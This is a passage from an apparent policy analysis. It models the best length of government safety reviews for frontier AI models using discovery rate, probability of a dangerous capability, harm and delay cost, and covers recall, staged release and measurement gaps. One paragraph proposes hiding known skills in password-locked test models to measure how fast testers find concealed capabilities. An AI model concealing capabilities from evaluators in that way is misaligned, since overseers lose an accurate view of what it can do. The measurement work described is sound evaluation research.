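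The longest review justified in this example is about 74 days, at h ≈ 0.014. In general, the maximum is qH/C divided by e, or about 37% of qH/C. To justify a 168-day review, a government would need qH/C to be at least 457 days, however fast its testers worked.

Better testing can therefore be worth much more than extra time. Raising h from 0.01 to 0.05 shortens the best review by 23 days and lifts the chance of finding the capability from 50% to 90%. The net benefit rises by the equivalent of 103 days of delay, so the improvement is worth paying for if it costs less than that delay would. At h = 0.01, testers would need 230 days to reach 90%, which is 50 days more than the avoided harm would justify. Larger token budgets, more staff and the developer's own scaffold could raise h without moving the release date.

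### Recall, staged release and uncertain risk

H is lower if a model can be withdrawn after release, because a recall would prevent some of the harm even if the review missed the problem. If a recall would prevent 80% of the harm, qH/C falls from 200 days to 40. The best review length then falls from 46 days to 14 at h = 0.05, and from 69 days to zero at h = 0.01. The original lengths would still apply to an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

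Economists have studied the same choice in other fields. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) looks for the best mix of testing before adoption and learning afterwards, when a regulator can still withdraw approval. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clear only after they begin and which are costly to undo. It also examines when a regulator should promise not to review an activity again. Such a promise would let an AI developer plan with confidence, but the regulator could no longer act on what users found after release.

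Staged release makes a longer review easier to justify because selected users get some of the model's benefits while testing continues, which lowers the daily cost of delay, C. Halving C raises qH/C to 400 days. The best review length then rises to 60 days at h = 0.05, to 139 days at h = 0.01, and from zero to 139 days at h = 0.005. The selected users might also find the dangerous capability, which would raise h, but each of them is another way the model could leak.

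Uncertainty about q, the chance of a dangerous capability, does not by itself change the best review length. If q is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, its average is 5% and the best length at h = 0.05 is still 46 days. Learning which kind of model is under review does help, because a 1% model would then get 14 days and a 9% model 58. The average review would be ten days shorter, and the average net benefit would rise by the equivalent of ten days of delay. A quick first test to separate ordinary updates from unusual models would be worth having if its burden were smaller than that of a ten-day delay.

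Reviewers can also update q during the review, since each day without a discovery makes it less likely that the capability is there. In the original example, letting the review end as soon as testers find something lengthens the planned search by only about a day, from 46 days to 47.

Shared blind spots matter more. If half of models' dangerous capabilities are ones that no one on the team could ever find, the review can prevent only half the harm, and qH/C falls to 100 days. The best length then drops to 32 days at h = 0.05, and from 69 days to zero at h = 0.01.

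### The missing measurements

Nobody has published reliable values of h, q, H or C for a frontier model. The discovery rate is probably the easiest to measure. Researchers could hide known skills in test models, as they already do with password-locked models, and record how many days different teams took to find them. The result would be approximate, because a hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. But it would show how much staff, tools and token budgets affect the time needed.

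Estimating q requires a record of how often reviews found dangerous capabilities and how often later tests of the same weights found ones the reviews had missed. For C, a developer knows roughly what sales it loses each day, but not what its users or defenders lose. Commey suggests estimating how soon each group could get an adequate substitute and how much capability a release would add for them. H is the hardest to estimate because it includes rare disasters whose harm nobody can calculate from past cases.

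A government that sets a fixed review length implicitly makes a judgment about these values. Solving the formula for qH/C shows what that judgment is, and the table gives the value at which each length would be best.

| Length of review | qH/C if h = 0.05 | qH/C if h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 23 days | 103 days |
| 30 days | 90 days | 135 days |
| 90 days | 1,800 days | 246 days |

If testers are fast, an official who favors a 30-day deadline would have to think the expected harm was 20 times as large, relative to the cost of delay, to favor 90 days instead. If testers are slow, less than twice as large would be enough. Two officials who agree about the danger could therefore want very different deadlines because they disagree about how fast the testers are.
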